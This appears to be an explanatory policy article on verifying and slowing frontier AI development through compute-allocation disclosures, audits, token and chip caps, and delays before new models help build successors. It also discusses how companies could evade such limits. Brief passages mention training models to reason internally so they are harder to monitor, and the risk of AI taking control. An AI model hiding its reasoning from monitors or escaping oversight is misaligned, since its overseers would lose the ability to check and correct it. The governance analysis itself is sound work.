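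To go faster, the company could divide the parameters among ten chips, so that each chip reads a tenth of them. The table compares ten chips that work separately with ten that work together. The last column assumes the chips spend an extra thousandth of a second per token exchanging data.

| | Separately | Together, no delay | Together, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second in each conversation | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
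| Conversations at once | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Total tokens per second | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |

If there were no delay, the company could cut the number of conversations it handles at once tenfold without losing output, but the delay means that this cut would halve output. The company could recover the loss by handling 100 conversations at once, if the chips had enough memory and computing power, but that would be only a fivefold cut.

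In this example, an inspector would also have to decide what to count. The ten separate chips hold ten complete sets of parameters and handle 500 conversations, and either ten or 500 could be called the number of copies. When the chips work together, they hold one set and handle 50 conversations.

Agents are even harder to count. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, and it can start other agents to do parts of the work. One agent might start 20 others that each finish within a minute. An inspector who counted before they started or after they finished would find one agent instead of 21, while a count over the whole day might reach thousands. The company could also lower the count by having a single agent do the 20 jobs in turn.

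In one such count, Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026 (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Its monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions that month, or roughly 45 an hour for each agent if the two figures cover the same agents. The count leaves out customers' agents and those on the company's other internal platforms. It also does not show how fast the agents worked or how much computing power they used.

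### Counting tokens or chips

Trading copies for speed would not get a company around a ceiling on tokens, since the fleet in the first example produces a million tokens a second either way. But a larger model does more arithmetic for each token, so a company under a token ceiling would have a reason to use its largest model. It would also have a reason to train models to reason internally instead of writing out their steps, which would make them harder to monitor.

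The forum post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* objects to a tax on tokens and recommends a hard cap on the computing power that AI companies use for their own research.

Chips are easier to measure. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the amount of compute and its allocation among the things that inspectors can verify now or could verify soon. But a fixed number of chips can do more work as models become more efficient. Anthropic said a task costs about 40 percent less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because of a lower price and better efficiency. If efficiency accounted for the whole reduction, the same chips could do about 67 percent more tasks.

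A chip limit would also have to cover rented chips. Some developers rent most of their computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates what developers use separately from what they own. Limiting only the leading developers would miss a large part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A developer at its ceiling could license its model to a cloud company that had no ceiling.

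### Using more inference to make up for less training

A developer can often get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem several times. For repeated attempts, the calculation is simple if each attempt succeeds or fails independently:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
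|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 20% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 percent | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01 percent | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |

Suppose a large model solves a problem 80 percent of the time, and a small one that costs a twentieth as much to run solves it 20 percent of the time. For the price of one attempt by the large model, a company could buy 20 attempts by the small one and have a 99 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer. A training limit that ruled out the large model would then make little difference on this problem.

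Repetition works only if the company can recognize the correct answer. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, and programmers can run tests on software. A business strategy or a long-range forecast has no comparable check, so the company might have one good answer among 20 and not know which it was. Repetition also fails when the model almost never succeeds, as in the table's last row, or when it makes the same mistake every time. Longer reasoning has similar limits, because a model that lacks a necessary fact may only build on a wrong guess.

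OpenAI's o3 had a capability score 22 points higher than GPT-4o's, although the two models had nearly the same pretraining loss. OpenAI designed o3 to reason at length before answering but also gave it more reinforcement learning, so the scores do not show how much of the gain came from the extra inference alone.

Inference can also substitute for some training. Generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning is inference, and so is generating training data for distillation. If a treaty limited training but not inference, a company could classify much of its training work as inference.

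### Moving chips from customers to research

The same chips can often serve customers one day and support research the next. Anthropic described its compute in its IPO filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

An operator can move a chip between uses mostly through software, by stopping one program and loading another. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB, and a server that reads 10 GB a second could load it in under two minutes. Inference systems already make smaller changes of this kind. Jiang and colleagues built one that reassigns chips between processing prompts and generating answers, and divides electricity among them.

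Starting a large training run would take longer, because thousands of chips would have to exchange data reliably. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H20, are also poorly suited to such runs. Even if preparation took two weeks, the company would be ready long before the US military could add warheads to its missiles. That would take the Navy about six months for its submarines and the Air Force years for its land-based missiles.

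The company would lose business by moving chips from serving customers to research. Anthropic says its customers already want more compute than it has, so it would have to turn some of them away. This would deter the company in normal times, but only weakly if it thought a few months of faster research would put it permanently ahead.

### Dean and Larsen's plan

Because chips move so easily, some researchers want to limit what companies use them for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, let independent auditors check the figures, and then shift compute away from research that makes models more capable. Both work with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and published the plan on its blog.

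Their plan has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip and who started the job. Most entries would also identify the model and the data.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using both AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. It publishes the shares, for example every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
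4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Because agents can start other agents, each research entry in the log would identify the agent that started the work and any jobs or agents that the work started. The auditor could then follow the work from one agent to the next and add up the chip-hours without deciding how many agents there were.

The table shows the plan's two example allocations, before and after a company shifts compute away from capabilities research. The figures are illustrative and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

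| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | About 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count toward the limit, so the capabilities share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. The capabilities category covers any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes training, experiments, data preparation, and the company's own use of AI for these purposes. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define the category precisely, but they think its exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large gains with compute in the other categories.

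They do not think the basic version of the plan could withstand determined cheating. They worry most about companies that use outside compute for research or relabel capabilities research. They estimate that with extra auditing the error would be about 6 percent, even if a company had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported a capabilities share of 15 percent could be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than it reported.

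To discourage false reports, they would first make the disclosures part of the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, and later move them into financial reports or another channel with stronger legal penalties. They expect chief executives who face such penalties to check their own companies more carefully.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use that time to agree on something stronger. They say they are not very confident in any single detail of the plan.

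ChinaTalk points out that each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a large cut in compute may slow a company less than the size of the cut suggests. For the same reason, a company that broke the limit would gain less than the increase in compute suggests. Returning capabilities research from 20 percent to 66 percent of its compute would more than triple the compute for that research, perhaps within days, but the resulting progress would take longer.

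AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a related plan that sets minimum shares of compute. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. They would also have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would therefore have to share it with competitors, so auditors would not have to judge every project. However, safety researchers might avoid testing the company's most advanced methods for fear of leaking them.

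Minimum shares would leave other gaps. A company could pay a customer to generate training data with its model, and the work would count as customer service. The proposal would therefore stop companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' conversations.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic's share-sale documents show that its actual spending is close to the first of Dean and Larsen's examples. Tom's Hardware used them to estimate how the company divided its spending on compute and infrastructure:

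| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The last row is broader than Dean and Larsen's capabilities category because it includes safety research and ordinary internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

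Anthropic has separately reported that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, and about 12 percent within research that AI carried out, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, so the true share may be higher. If research took 66 percent of the company's compute that week, safety work took about 4 percent of the total, the same as "other research" in the first example.

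A limit on research's share of compute would let research grow as a company's total compute grows. Anthropic's total spending on compute nearly quadrupled in a year. If the company had cut its research share to 20 percent in the first half of 2026, it would still have spent about $1.8 billion on research, 50 percent more than a year earlier. If total spending kept growing at that rate, in about 11 months 20 percent of it would equal what the company actually spent on research in early 2026. New START's ceilings were fixed numbers that did not rise with either country's spending. To hold research compute steady, governments would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total number of chip-hours.

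Anthropic uses compute allocation as one of three measures of its pace of development, and says it expects the numbers would shift if companies coordinated a slowdown. Its safety figure covers a single week. A company that knew which week it would report could do more safety work that week and then return to capabilities research, so auditors would need the complete log.

The tools for checking chips from outside are also unfinished. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a LessWrong post from December 1 by David (in Somerville) (2026), concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require data centers to shut down, with inspectors and satellites watching for violations. David is not an expert, but Baker and colleagues reached a similar view of the technical tools. Dean and Larsen's plan could start sooner because it relies on companies' own records and on auditors with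 whom the companies cooperate.

### Delays before a new model can help build the next one

A rule can also limit when a company uses a model. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. He recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

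Amodei wants Congress to make the longer wait compulsory for frontier companies. A qualified agency could extend it, and companies could still use the new model for safety work. The agency could also block training or deployment above certain capability levels if safety had not kept up. Amodei prefers this to caps on compute but has not suggested specific levels, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

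The purpose is to slow a cycle in which each model helps to build a better one. Suppose a company cannot start on the next model until it is allowed to use the latest one. The number of new models it can build in a year is:

Models per year = 365 ÷ (days to build a model + days of delay)

| Days to build each model | No delay | 14-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
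| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 26 | 13 | 3.5 |

A 14-day delay hardly matters if each model takes six months, but it halves the pace if each takes two weeks. The delay therefore has the most effect when AI is improving fastest, without anyone having to adjust it. The table overstates the effect today, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. A delay would remove only the part of that gain that depends on having the newest model.

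The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer delay, with companies allowed to use an AI for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A model would then usually reach the public before it could help build its successors, which would give outsiders time to study it.

A delay would still have to be verified. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors would have to check that no internal job was running the restricted model and that the company was not getting the same help from its public version or a competitor's model. These checks require an account of all the company's compute, much like the one Dean and Larsen propose.

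Anthropic currently decides for itself which of its work counts as capabilities research and which as exempt safety work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, criticizes this and argues that outsiders cannot verify the company's related decision to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. The criticism is fair of the current measures. Amodei's proposed law would put outside evaluators in every frontier company with about the same access as employees, so they could at least examine how each company classifies its work.

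Lifland also warns that if rules delay only training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods while they waited and could apply them all at once when the next run began. These unused methods would resemble warheads in storage, except that a rival could copy them. Delaying the use of a new model in research would reduce this buildup, because research would go more slowly. But the company would already have the finished model on its servers and could put it to work the same day it abandoned the delay.
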